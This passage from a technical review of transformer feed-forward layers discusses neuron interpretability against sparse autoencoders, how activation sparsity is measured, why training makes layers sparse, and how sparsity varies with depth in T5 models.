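| Random transformer | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The neurons of a trained model get probing scores close to the autoencoder's, but so do the neurons of an untrained model. An untrained network still responds differently to different words, and a classifier can probably guess a review's sentiment quite well from its words. A probing score of 0.827 is therefore no evidence that a layer has stored concepts. Only the gain over the untrained model's score of 0.798 can reflect training. That gain is 0.029 for Gemma's neurons and 0.048 for its autoencoder. The neurons'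 gain is about 60% of the autoencoder's on Gemma and over 90% on Llama. These gains are a few hundredths, while the uncertainty that Ye and colleagues report for most of the probing scores is above 0.1.

In the description test on Gemma, neurons score only 0.031 above the random-transformer control, while the autoencoder scores 0.103 above it. The autoencoder also did better than neurons on Claude 3 Sonnet. But keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token closes most of the gap in both models. Much of the autoencoder's advantage in this test may therefore come from ignoring weak activations rather than from finding better directions.

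However, this simple fix loses information. On Gemma, the ten most active neurons account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder, and they do worse than the random transformer at probing. The neurons that are easy to describe at any moment thus contribute only a small part of the layer's output, and the weaker activations that make neurons hard to describe carry useful information.

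Autoencoders more often split a simple concept, such as words that start with "S", across several features, while neurons hardly do so at all. On Gemma the autoencoder scores 0.087 on this test and the neurons 0.000 (lower is better), but the random transformer also does well, with 0.007. Autoencoders are better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, scoring 0.170 on Gemma compared with 0.041 for neurons (higher is better). On Llama the neurons score 0.048, no better than the random transformer's 0.053, though Ye and colleagues warn that this score is very unstable.

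One of the researchers also examined 50 units of each kind from Gemma without knowing which kind each was. Of the neurons, 8 responded to a concept, 6 to a surface pattern and 36 to nothing recognisable. The corresponding counts were 9, 6 and 35 for the autoencoder features and 11, 16 and 23 for the transcoder features. By this stricter standard, most neurons and most autoencoder features are unreadable. Only the transcoder does clearly better, mainly because more of its features respond to surface patterns.

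The two methods scored similarly but mostly found different things. Ye and colleagues compared the values of Gemma's neurons with the output directions of the transcoder's features. Only 527 pairs were nearly identical (a cosine similarity above 0.9), which is 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the features. For 66% of the features, no neuron had a similarity above 0.3, and in a sample of these unmatched features, 14 responded to a concept. If superposition is right, these may be real concepts that the model spreads over several neurons. They could also be patterns that the transcoder introduced, and the data don't show which explanation is correct. Ye and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because other researchers have found readable autoencoder features even in transformers with random weights.

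### When neurons specialise

Training does not always produce superposition. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with a single hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters. The correct output depends on a different direction of the input in each cluster, so the network must identify an input's cluster and apply the right rule, without being given any information about the clusters.

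The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights lie almost entirely along the directions of one cluster. They called it monosemantic (having a single meaning) if that cluster also accounts for more than half of its squared activation. If a neuron were equally active on all clusters, each would account for 4% of its squared activation.

| Activation function | Neurons in use, out of 4,096 | Specialised | Monosemantic, among the specialised |
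|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

Random weights produced almost no specialised neurons. Gating seems to help. About 40% of the neurons in use are both specialised and monosemantic in the two gated networks, compared with 10% for ReLU and 36% for GELU. In a gated neuron, one weight vector could detect the cluster while the other applies its rule, but both vectors had to lie along the same cluster's directions for the neuron to count here, so the two roles may not be separate.

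These networks have thousands of neurons for 25 clusters, so the clusters don't have to share neurons. A language model has far more facts and concepts than neurons. The experiment shows that training can assign one neuron to one feature when there are enough neurons. This fits the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT, since common words occur often enough to justify a neuron each. The experiment gives no reason to expect that rare facts also get their own neurons, and Abedsoltan and colleagues make their claim only for simple networks.

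### How much a model can memorise

Measurements of capacity avoid the question of where a fact is and ask how many a model can learn. Jia and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which the number of memorised facts grew in proportion to the model's size. With repeated training on the same facts, it approached a limit:

C = C_max − α·exp(−βE)

C is the number of facts memorised after E passes through the data, C_max is the limit for a model of that size, and α and β are constants. Each further pass closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between C and C_max. The study concluded that a model could hardly memorise all the facts in a public database such as Wikidata during ordinary training. It also found that models store redundant facts inefficiently, which would make sense if models store a statement and its reverse separately, as the edits by Meng and colleagues suggest.

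These figures are for whole models, so they do not show how much of the capacity is in the feed-forward layers. Jia and colleagues list two competing hypotheses, one that knowledge is mainly in feed-forward layers and one that attention plays the larger role. They also report a 2024 finding that changing keys is generally more effective than changing values. Dai and colleagues and ROME both change values, so if the finding holds up, the editing results so far may understate what feed-forward layers can store.

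When someone needs to know exactly where a fact is stored, developers can keep it outside the model's weights. In this approach, which Jia and colleagues call explicit memory, the system searches a collection of texts, vectors or linked facts and gives the model what it finds. Explicit memory is closer than a feed-forward layer to the 2015 network that answered questions about short stories, because anyone can read, replace or delete a single entry without retraining the model. The persistent vectors of Sukhbaatar and colleagues are separate entries, like those in explicit memory, but their contents come from training, like those of a feed-forward layer, so reading them raises the same difficulties as reading neurons.

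## How activation sparsity is measured

Superposition works best when few features are present at once, so it matters how many neurons are active on a token and how often each neuron is active. Researchers use "sparsity" for several measures of this activity, which can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

### Counting active neurons

In a ReLU layer, we can measure sparsity by counting the nonzero activations. Suppose we run a set of tokens through the layer and write the activations in a grid, with one row per token and one column per neuron. The active fraction is the share of entries in the whole grid that are nonzero, which equals the average share of neurons active per token. A neuron's firing rate is the share of entries in its column that are nonzero. The used fraction is the share of columns with at least one nonzero entry, and a dead neuron is one whose column contains only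 zeros. Papers usually report the share of zeros, so a layer with an active fraction of 3% is 97% sparse.

If the grid has N nonzero entries and u neurons are active at least once, then

N/(mT) = (u/m) × (N/(uT))

or, in words,

active fraction = used fraction × mean firing rate of the used neurons

The identity is exact as long as all three quantities come from the same text. The table shows it for three layers of five neurons each, on a four-token text.

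| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons active on token 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Neurons active on token 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| Neurons active on token 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 3 |
| Neurons active on token 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| Active fraction | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Used fraction | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Mean firing rate of used neurons | 100% | 40% | 25% |

Layers A and B have the same active fraction, but all of A's activity comes from two neurons that are always active, while B's is spread across all five. Layer C has a lower active fraction than A but uses twice as many neurons.

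Real layers can differ in the same way. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer decoder with 32,768 neurons per layer and measured both fractions on batches of 8,192 tokens. In the layer with the fewest active neurons per token (2.6%), 86.1% of neurons fired at least once in a batch, compared with only 71.0% in the layer with the most (7.1%). By the identity, the neurons that fired at least once did so on average for about 3% of tokens in the sparser layer and 10% in the denser one.

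A mean firing rate doesn't show how much the rate varies between neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured the firing rates of all 3,072 neurons in one layer of T5. A few neurons were active on around half of the tokens, but about 93.5% were active on less than a tenth.

Papers also name these measures differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses "activation sparsity" for a neuron's firing rate, the share of its activations that are above zero, measured over 100 million tokens. A neuron with a higher "sparsity" in that paper is therefore active more often.

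### How much text it takes to call a neuron dead

A neuron counts as dead if it never activates on the sampled text, so adding text can lower the number of dead neurons but never raise it. Wild and Anderson used 8,192 tokens, Li and colleagues used 409,600, and Voita and colleagues used over 20 million, from sources including court opinions, medical abstracts and code. Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in their T5 layer. Its least active neuron activated on around 0.001% of tokens, or about four in their sample. If such a neuron activates at random, it has a 92% chance of counting as dead in a sample of 8,192 tokens, but in 20 million it would activate about 200 times. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear even in their larger sample.

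A small sample can identify neurons that a model doesn't need. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that was inactive throughout one batch, about 30% of the total. This made no statistical difference to accuracy over the rest of training, whereas switching off the same share at random made performance collapse. The test would have been less reliable earlier in training, because 12.2% of the neurons in one layer were inactive in the first batch but became active later.

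*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) tracks the share of neurons still unused after a given number of tokens. In OPT-6.7B (2022), about half of the neurons were unused after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text. About 3% of the model's neurons are active on each token, so if every neuron fired independently at that rate, only about 1% (0.97¹⁵⁰) would still be unused. The paper concludes that the model reuses neurons within a text. However, the comparison assumes that all neurons in a layer fire at the same rate, and Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in OPT. Part of the gap may therefore come from neurons that rarely or never fire on any text.

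### Choosing a cutoff when nothing is exactly zero

Smooth activation functions produce almost no exact zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back* reports that 97% of activations are zero in OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which has gated layers with SiLU. Replacing GELU and SiLU with ReLU and training the models on another 30 billion tokens raised the share of zeros to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell by only 1.6 percentage points in Falcon and 1.3 in Llama. A count of exact zeros therefore reflects the choice of activation function at least as much as what a model has learned.

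Some recent models still allow an exact count of zero activations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in an 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H, which squares the output of ReLU. For most current models, though, researchers have to decide which activations are small enough to ignore. The simplest method is a magnitude threshold, which counts a neuron as active if its absolute activation exceeds some cutoff ε. The threshold uses absolute values because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, a gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative.

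A single cutoff ε rarely suits every layer, because activations differ in scale between layers. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) lists the cutoffs that produce the same relative error in each layer of LLaMA-2-7B. For an error of 10%, the cutoff is 0.0016 in layer 1 and 0.0191 in layer 11. Using one cutoff for both would therefore distort layer 1's output far more than layer 11's.

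TEAL, the method in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024), instead sets each cutoff so that a chosen share of the absolute values falls at or below it. According to *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025), setting these cutoffs once, on about 20,000 tokens, gives 40–50% sparsity with little loss of accuracy. But a cutoff at the median makes every layer 50% sparse on the calibration text by construction. The rule that Lin and colleagues applied to speech models, which counts the top 1% of a layer's activations as active, also fixes every layer's sparsity in advance. Such rules can show how much damage a given sparsity does, but not which layer is naturally sparser.

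A small activation can also have a large effect if the weights it multiplies are large. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a value vector of length 50 writes more to the residual stream than one with an activation of 1 and a value of length 2. A measure called CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation) allows for this by ranking neurons by the length of what they write, aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation. It then omits the shortest writes until the error in the layer's output reaches a set level:

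CETT = ‖sum of the omitted writes‖ / ‖FF(x)‖

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) compared CETT with two other methods, applying one cutoff to all layers and keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer. At equal sparsity, CETT always gave the lowest perplexity. They defined a model's sparsity as the share of neurons it can omit before perplexity rises by 1%. By this measure, a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters had 61% fewer active neurons than when counting nonzero activations. So even in a model with exact zeros, most of the nonzero activations may contribute very little.

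### The top-p rule and critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues wanted a rule that needs no calibration text and works for any model. Their top-p rule keeps just enough of a vector's largest entries, by absolute value, to make up at least a fraction p of the sum of all the absolute values. It sets the rest to zero, and the sparsity is the share of entries set to zero.

| Vector | Summed magnitude | Entries kept at p = 0.9 | Sparsity |
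|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −3, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | 10 | 6, −3 | 60% |
| (2, −2, 2, 2, −2) | 10 | All five | 0% |
| (96, −3, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | 100 | 96 | 80% |

For the vector that starts with 6, the magnitudes of the kept entries must add up to at least 9, so 6 and −3 are just enough. When all five entries have a magnitude of 2, any four add up to only 8, so the rule keeps all five. Multiplying a vector by ten doesn't change which entries are kept, so differences in scale between layers don't affect the measurement. However, the rule is sensitive to outliers. Raising the 6 to 96 makes the rule drop the −3, even though the −3 hasn't changed. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that very large activations explain some unusually high sparsity values in Gemma3-27B.

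They also tested top-k, which keeps the k largest entries, and max-p, which keeps every entry that is at least a fraction p of the largest. Top-k and top-p gave very similar results, and max-p did worse in some cases. They chose top-p because the same values of p work across models of different sizes, whereas k has to be chosen again for each size.

To find how much sparsity a model can tolerate, the paper applies the same p in every layer, lowers it step by step and measures average accuracy on nine tasks. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. If the intact model scores 70%, the sparsified one must score at least 69.3%.

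Critical sparsity measures how many activations a model can do without, rather than how many are zero. Removing an exact zero changes nothing, so a model's critical sparsity is at least as high as its share of exact zeros. Any activations removed beyond that share are nonzero, and the model can do without them perhaps because other neurons supply the same information or because the tasks don't require it. Critical sparsity also varies considerably from task to task, which would be odd if it only counted inactive neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since a rule adapted to each layer might remove more.

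### Which vector is sparse

One can apply these rules to several vectors in a gated feed-forward layer. The table gives the critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured for the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the earlier notation, in which G holds the gate vectors and K holds the keys.

| Vector | Formula | One entry for each | What a zero makes unnecessary | Critical sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
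| Input | x | Dimension of the residual stream | Multiplying that entry by its weights in G and K | 37% |
| Gate | f(xGᵀ) | Neuron | Comparing the input with the neuron's key, and adding its value | 28% |
| Up-projection | xKᵀ | Neuron | Comparing the input with the neuron's gate vector, and adding its value | 31% |
| Intermediate | f(xGᵀ) ⊙ xKᵀ | Neuron | Adding the neuron's value | 52% |

Only the intermediate vector holds the neurons' activations, so its sparsity is the relevant measure for the key-value reading. The input's entries do not correspond to neurons. The intermediate vector can probably have the most entries set to zero without much harm to the model, because each entry is a product, which is small if either factor is small. But a program has to compute both factors to find the small products, so skipping them saves little time unless the program can predict which ones they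 are. Engineers therefore often work with the input or the gate, and many published sparsity figures are for those vectors.

Comparing sparsity figures for different vectors can be misleading. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) cites Szatkowski and colleagues as finding a critical sparsity of at most 40% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and compares this with nearly 90% for its own method, which replaces SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and continues training with a penalty on large activations. The 40% limit holds for the input, gate and up-projection vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, but the figure for its intermediate vector is 52%. Lomeli and colleagues measure zeros in the gate, where the corresponding figure is 28%, so their improvement is even larger when both figures are for the gate.

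They also use a different tolerance, a rise of less than 1% in the loss on held-out text. In one of their models, with 0.81 billion parameters, 89% of gate values were zero and the loss rose by 0.7%, from 2.145 to 2.160. Perplexity rose by about 1.5%, which would exceed Luo and colleagues' limit. A "1% drop in quality" can therefore mean at least three different things. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 28% and 89%, which shows that training can greatly change how much sparsity a model tolerates.

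### Zero weights and expert routing

Developers can also make a model sparse by pruning it, or permanently setting some of its weights to zero. A pruned weight stays at zero for every input, whereas a neuron that is inactive on one token can be active on the next. A low active fraction therefore doesn't imply that one can delete most of a layer. In the T5 model that Li and colleagues trained, only about 3% of the neurons are active on a token on average, but different tokens activate different neurons.

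In mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, a small component called a router chooses which experts in a layer process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token. The designers fix this share in advance, so it isn't evidence of what the model has learned. Each expert has its own neurons, and Szatkowski and colleagues found that these experts tolerate about as much activation sparsity as ordinary feed-forward layers do.

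When a model uses only some of its experts and only some of the neurons inside them, the two active fractions multiply. Lomeli and colleagues trained a model that uses two of eight experts, or 25%, and made 88.6% of the gate values inside the experts zero, which raised the loss by 4.2%. The active neurons are 11.4% of those in the selected experts, but about 2.9% of all the neurons in the layer.

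## Why training makes feed-forward layers sparse

Before training, about half the neurons in a ReLU layer are active on any token, because random keys produce positive and negative scores about equally often. In the T5-Base model that Li and colleagues trained, the active fraction fell to an average of 2.7% across 24 layers, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. It also falls in newer models. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters and squared ReLU, and its active fraction fell from about 50% to 18%. Neither training objective rewards inactive neurons, so the sparsity needs another explanation.

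### Training on random data

In 2022 Li and colleagues tested whether a model needs few neurons at a time because labels group similar images together, because natural images have a lot of structure, or because a large model can fit a limited training set with capacity to spare. They used a vision transformer, a 12-layer encoder that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They replaced its usual GELU with ReLU so that they could count zero activations.

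They first trained the model normally, to classify about 14 million images. They then trained it with random labels, with random pixels in place of the images, and with an endless supply of new random images and labels. In the last case the model never saw the same example twice, so it could not fit the data by memorising examples. The table compares each result with normal training.

| Training data | Sparser than normal | Denser than normal | Active fraction |
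|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Layers 1–5 | Layers 6–12 | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random images | Layers 1–4 | Last few layers | Below 10% in every layer |
| Endless random images and labels | Layers 1–4 | Layers 5–8 | About 10–20% in layers 5–8 |

The layers stayed sparse in all three tests, with every active fraction far below 50%. A layer can therefore become sparse even when it has nothing meaningful to represent. The data still affect how sparse each layer becomes, and the early layers respond differently from the later ones. As the share of random labels rose to 70%, the active fraction fell. The later layers became denser only when all the labels were random. All of these tests used images, so they are less direct evidence about language models.

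Li and colleagues also trained much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer of between 32 and 131,072 neurons. On a fixed set of random images, the fraction of active neurons was highest in networks just wide enough to fit the data, and lower in both narrower and wider ones. On endless random data, the fraction was close to zero. This may be because a neuron's contribution is mostly noise when there is nothing to learn, so training can reduce the network's errors by switching the neuron off.

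### The first steps of training

Li and colleagues proved a version of this idea for the start of training. Training computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a ReLU layer produces the model's final output f = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is its value. Let the loss be half the squared distance between f and a target y. If neuron j is active, the loss changes with its score sⱼ at the rate

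∂ℓ/∂sⱼ = (f − y)·vⱼ = aⱼ‖vⱼ‖² + (sum of aᵢ vᵢ·vⱼ over the other neurons) − y·vⱼ

Before training, the values are random vectors with an average of zero, and they are independent of each other and of the target. Averaged over the possible starting values, the last two terms are therefore zero, which leaves

average of ∂ℓ/∂sⱼ = aⱼ × average of ‖vⱼ‖²

This is positive for every active neuron, so a step against the gradient lowers the neuron's score on average.

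For example, take a single neuron with an activation of 2, a target output of 3, and a value that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the value is 1, the output is 2 and the gradient is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, so training raises the activation. If the value is −1, the output is −2 and the gradient is (−2 − 3) × (−1) = 5, so training lowers the activation, and more strongly. The average gradient is 2, which equals the activation times the average squared value. Training therefore lowers the activation on average, because the error is larger when the value pushes the output away from the target.

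Li and colleagues proved that the average gradient is also positive for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. But the theorem holds only for the last layer at initialisation. After the first update, the values depend on the targets, so y·vⱼ no longer averages zero, and training can strengthen a neuron that helps the prediction.

The squared-error formula alone also does not explain why neurons switch off, because the average push is proportional to the activation and fades as the activation approaches zero. However, a neuron has one key for all inputs, so lowering its score on one input also lowers it on similar inputs. This can push the score below zero on inputs where the neuron was barely active. In BERT models that Li and colleagues trained, the scores became mostly negative early in training. The same happened when GELU replaced ReLU, but not with tanh, which treats positive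 and negative scores symmetrically.

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to earlier layers. For a given input, each later ReLU either passes a score on or blocks it, so the later layers together act like a single matrix. Each neuron then has an effective value, its total effect on the model's output. The effective values of different neurons can overlap because their effects pass through the same active neurons in later layers, but at initialisation this overlap is never negative on average. The sum over the other neurons therefore adds to the downward push or leaves it unchanged. This proof, too, covers only ReLU at the start of training.

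Shvetsov and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could sustain this process. If a layer's inputs are positive because they come from an earlier ReLU, lowering its scores also makes its weights more negative on average, which pushes more scores below zero. They observed this drift in a five-layer network without attention, trained on random numbers. As they expected, the first layer was the only one that did not drift, because its inputs had not passed through an activation function. It is less clear that the same loop operates in a transformer, where the input to a feed-forward layer is a normalised copy of the residual stream and has entries of both signs.

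The outcome is similar in transformers, whatever the mechanism. In a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters, 89.0% of the scores were negative with ReLU and 89.3% with GELU. Smooth functions therefore seem to share the tendency toward negative scores, which ReLU turns into exact zeros. This would explain why developers can replace GELU with ReLU after training with little loss of accuracy. Shvetsov and colleagues did so in a vision transformer and trained it for one more pass through the data. Afterward, 74% of its activations were zero, and accuracy had fallen only from 70.30% to 70.15%.

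The evidence on normalisation is less consistent. Shvetsov and colleagues found that only 43.6% of scores were negative in ResNet-18, an image network that centres each channel's scores over a batch of examples. They concluded that centring suppresses the drift. But when Li and colleagues removed this step from the same type of network, the sparsity of most layers hardly changed.

### When each layer becomes sparse

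The theorems cover only the start of training, so learning what happens later requires tracking real models. In 2024 Wild and Anderson tracked their six-layer decoder through its million training steps. The active fraction fell first in the last layer, then in the fifth, and then in the lower layers, nearly in order from top to bottom. Most of the change had happened by step 70,000.

Neurons became inactive across whole batches of 8,192 tokens on a different schedule, with few doing so in the first 8,000 steps and many after that. In the first layer, 83.8% of the neurons were active in the first batch but inactive at the end. The last layer, where activity per token fell first, had the smallest share of such neurons, at 3.8%.

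Neurons are usually thought to die by accident, when an unusual batch changes a neuron's weights so much that it never activates again. Wild and Anderson argue that such accidents should happen throughout training, or mostly when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is highest. They found that few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps, which include the peak learning rate. But the rate declines very slowly after its peak. If the decline lasts for the whole run, the rate at step 50,000 is still above 99% of its maximum, so the model lost most of these neurons at close to the peak rate. The timing therefore shows that the stage of training matters, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the learning rate.

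Their masking experiment, in which permanently switching off the unused neurons at step 50,000 did not affect accuracy, suggests that these neurons were surplus by then, but they were not surplus at the start of training. Wild and Anderson trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using, and it performed substantially worse. Its first layer had 7,455 neurons instead of 32,768 and used 1,364 of them, or 18%, compared with 23% in the first model. The other layers also used about the same share as before. The number of neurons a layer ends up using is therefore a poor guide to how many it should have at the start. Wild and Anderson suggest that each layer can use only a certain share of its random starting neurons, so a layer that starts with fewer neurons ends up with fewer useful ones.

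### Flat minima and noise

Other explanations cover all of training. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Training on random batches adds noise to every step, which tends to drive a model out of sharp minima and into flat ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that sparsity is one way a model can become less sensitive to small weight changes. A small change to an inactive ReLU neuron's key usually leaves the neuron inactive, so it still contributes nothing.

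Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned this idea into an equation. For one token, let gⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with neuron j's activation. The gradient for the neuron's key is gⱼx if the neuron is active and zero if it isn't, so its squared length is gⱼ²‖x‖² or zero. Adding these up over the layer and averaging over the data gives

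average number of active neurons = F / (average of gⱼ²‖x‖² over active neurons)

where F is the average sum of the squared gradients. With cross-entropy, F equals a measure of the loss's curvature, which the paper calls augmented flatness (a lower value means a flatter minimum). For inputs with many tokens, the equation needs a version of the network in which every token has its own copy of the weights.

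This equation is true of any ReLU layer at any stage of training, so explaining sparsity requires knowing which quantity changes. When the researchers measured both F and the denominator in vision transformers, F rose during training, so the loss became sharper by this measure. The active fraction fell because the denominator rose faster. A preference for flat minima may have slowed the rise in F, but whether it did cannot be determined from these measurements. Late in training on the ImageNet image dataset, the active fraction rose again.

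A second experiment supports their view better. With ReLU, a neuron with a negative score has an activation of zero, and small changes in the score do not change it. To separate these two properties, the researchers trained a vision transformer with activation functions they had designed to have a flat stretch at a value other than zero. In most layers, at least 70% of the activations ended up on the flat stretch. Training thus seems to favour states in which a neuron does not respond to small changes, which is hard to explain if training simply shrinks activations. The researchers also added a component to this model to strengthen the effect, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

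Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, focused on the noise itself, which has a stronger effect when training steps are large. In their experiments, the loss plateaued at a high level until they reduced the step size. The longer it stayed there, the sparser the network's features became, even though no term in the loss rewarded sparsity. The simple networks of Li and colleagues were also sparser at higher learning rates. In Wild and Anderson's decoder, the share of neurons active at least once in a batch fell from 77.2% to 69.7% when they raised the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, but raising it further to 0.005 made no difference. According to Peng and colleagues (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues proved their explanation only for a very simple two-layer network.

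These explanations can all be partly right. The gradient theorems describe a push toward sparsity that exists before a model has learned anything, while noise and flatness could keep neurons inactive later in training. None of them yet predicts how sparse a particular layer of a trained transformer will be.

### Width, depth and model size

Larger models tend to be sparser, but width and depth have different effects. When Li and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers of T5, the active fraction fell while the number of active neurons rose. Wild and Anderson compared decoders with between 8,192 and 32,768 neurons per layer and also found a lower active fraction in the wider ones. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of neurons to perform well and gains less from each one beyond that.

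The two studies disagree on the effect of depth. In Li and colleagues' 32-layer T5 encoder, many of the middle layers had active fractions below 1%, while no layer in their shallower models was that sparse. Wild and Anderson found no clear trend in the active fraction across decoders with 6, 10 and 14 layers, and the deeper ones used a larger share of their neurons over a batch. They tested a much smaller range of depths, so they could have missed an effect that appears only in deep models.

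Newer results fit the finding for T5. In 2026 Cetin and colleagues used a penalty on activations to train decoders with 8 to 38 layers and 5,632 neurons in each layer. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 24 in the largest (2 billion). Width cannot explain the drop, because it was the same in every model. But the largest model was also trained on four times as much text, which may have contributed.

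In gated models without exact zeros, Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity also tends to rise with model size. The trend was less regular in the Qwen2.5 family, which they attribute to depth and width changing unevenly between its models. Larger models therefore tend to tolerate more sparsity, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller share of their neurons is active.

### Penalties and top-k selection

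Developers can also make a model sparser on purpose. The simplest way is to add an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to the average absolute activation times a small constant. A neuron then stays active only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Cetin and colleagues tested this on a 28-layer decoder with 1.5 billion parameters and gated layers.

| Activation function and penalty | Active neurons out of 5,632 | Average task accuracy | Loss |
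|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU, penalty from the start | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| ReLU, penalty from the start, repairs to dead neurons | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| ReLU, 15 times the penalty, introduced late | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

With the penalty, only 0.5% of neurons are active on an average token, yet accuracy is almost the same as without it. The model reached this level of sparsity after about 1,000 of its 30,000 training steps. By then, over 30% of its neurons were dead, or inactive on every token in a step of about a million tokens. The researchers repaired these neurons by moving their gate vectors slightly towards new random values after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the average number of active neurons stayed at 29.

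The timing of the penalty also matters. The model in the last row of the table trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, and the penalty then rose to full strength over the next 5,000 steps. This model ended with nearly four times as many active neurons as a model penalized from the start, although its full penalty was 15 times as strong. A penalty at the very start of training, when the gradient theorems apply, may therefore be more effective than a stronger one later.

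Li and colleagues had already tried an L1 penalty on a vision transformer in 2022. A mild penalty reduced the active fraction from 5.67% to 4.52%, left accuracy almost unchanged, and raised accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise from 39.5% to 42.8%. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced the active fraction to 1.60% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.6 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also trained models with top-k selection, which allows at most k active neurons on each token from the first training step. An L1 penalty, by contrast, lets the number vary between tokens. With at most 128 of 3,072 neurons active, a vision transformer classified 74.83% of images correctly, compared with 74.85% without the limit. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the model with the limit scored 30.8% and the one without it scored 25.4%. They suggest that the limit makes it harder for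 a model to memorise wrong labels.

Too much sparsity harms a model, but the threshold varies widely. Shvetsov and colleagues combined results from several kinds of network and found that performance was nearly flat up to about 70% zeros and then fell steeply. Their GPT-style model maintained its performance up to about 91%. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters lost only about 0.3% in accuracy when Li and colleagues limited it to 128 of its 16,384 neurons, which is more than 99% zeros. The 70% figure, an average over very different networks, is therefore far too low as a limit for large transformers.

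## Sparsity by depth in encoders and encoder-decoder models

A model's average active fraction can hide large differences between its layers. In the T5-Base model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022, the densest layer uses about 369 of its 3,072 neurons on an average token (12.0%), and the sparsest uses about 34 (1.1%). The dense layers tend to be at both ends of the encoder and of the decoder. This pattern differs in some other encoders.

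### T5's two stacks

The model has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. It was trained for 100,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, to fill in stretches removed from passages of up to 512 tokens. In both stacks, the first few and last few layers were denser than those in between. Li and colleagues plot every layer but give numbers only for the average and the two extremes. The average over all 24 layers is 2.7% and the densest layer is at 12%, so the other 23 average about 2.3%, and few of them can be near 12%.

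The profile was nearly the same on text the model had not seen in training. It also changed little after further training to answer questions from Wikipedia passages, so it is not specific to filling gaps in web text.

Sparsity seems to depend more on a layer's position relative to the two ends of the encoder than on its number. Layer 12 is the last encoder layer in T5-Base, but in the 32-layer encoder it is well inside the sparse middle, where many layers have activation rates below 1%.

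Runwal, Pedapati and Chen (2024), in *From PEFT to DEFT*, report separate averages for the encoder and the decoder. They adapted released T5 models to SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are short phrases from a passage, by training small added modules and freezing the original weights. They then repeated this with a penalty on active neurons, weighted equally for the encoder and decoder.

| Model | Encoder, no penalty | Decoder, no penalty | Encoder, with penalty | Decoder, with penalty |
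|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 4.76% | 4.07% | 3.51% | 1.95% |
| T5-Base | 2.64% | 3.22% | 1.61% | 0.96% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 99.99% | 99.96% | 61.53% | 18.70% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 99.97% | 99.82% | 46.80% | 9.38% |

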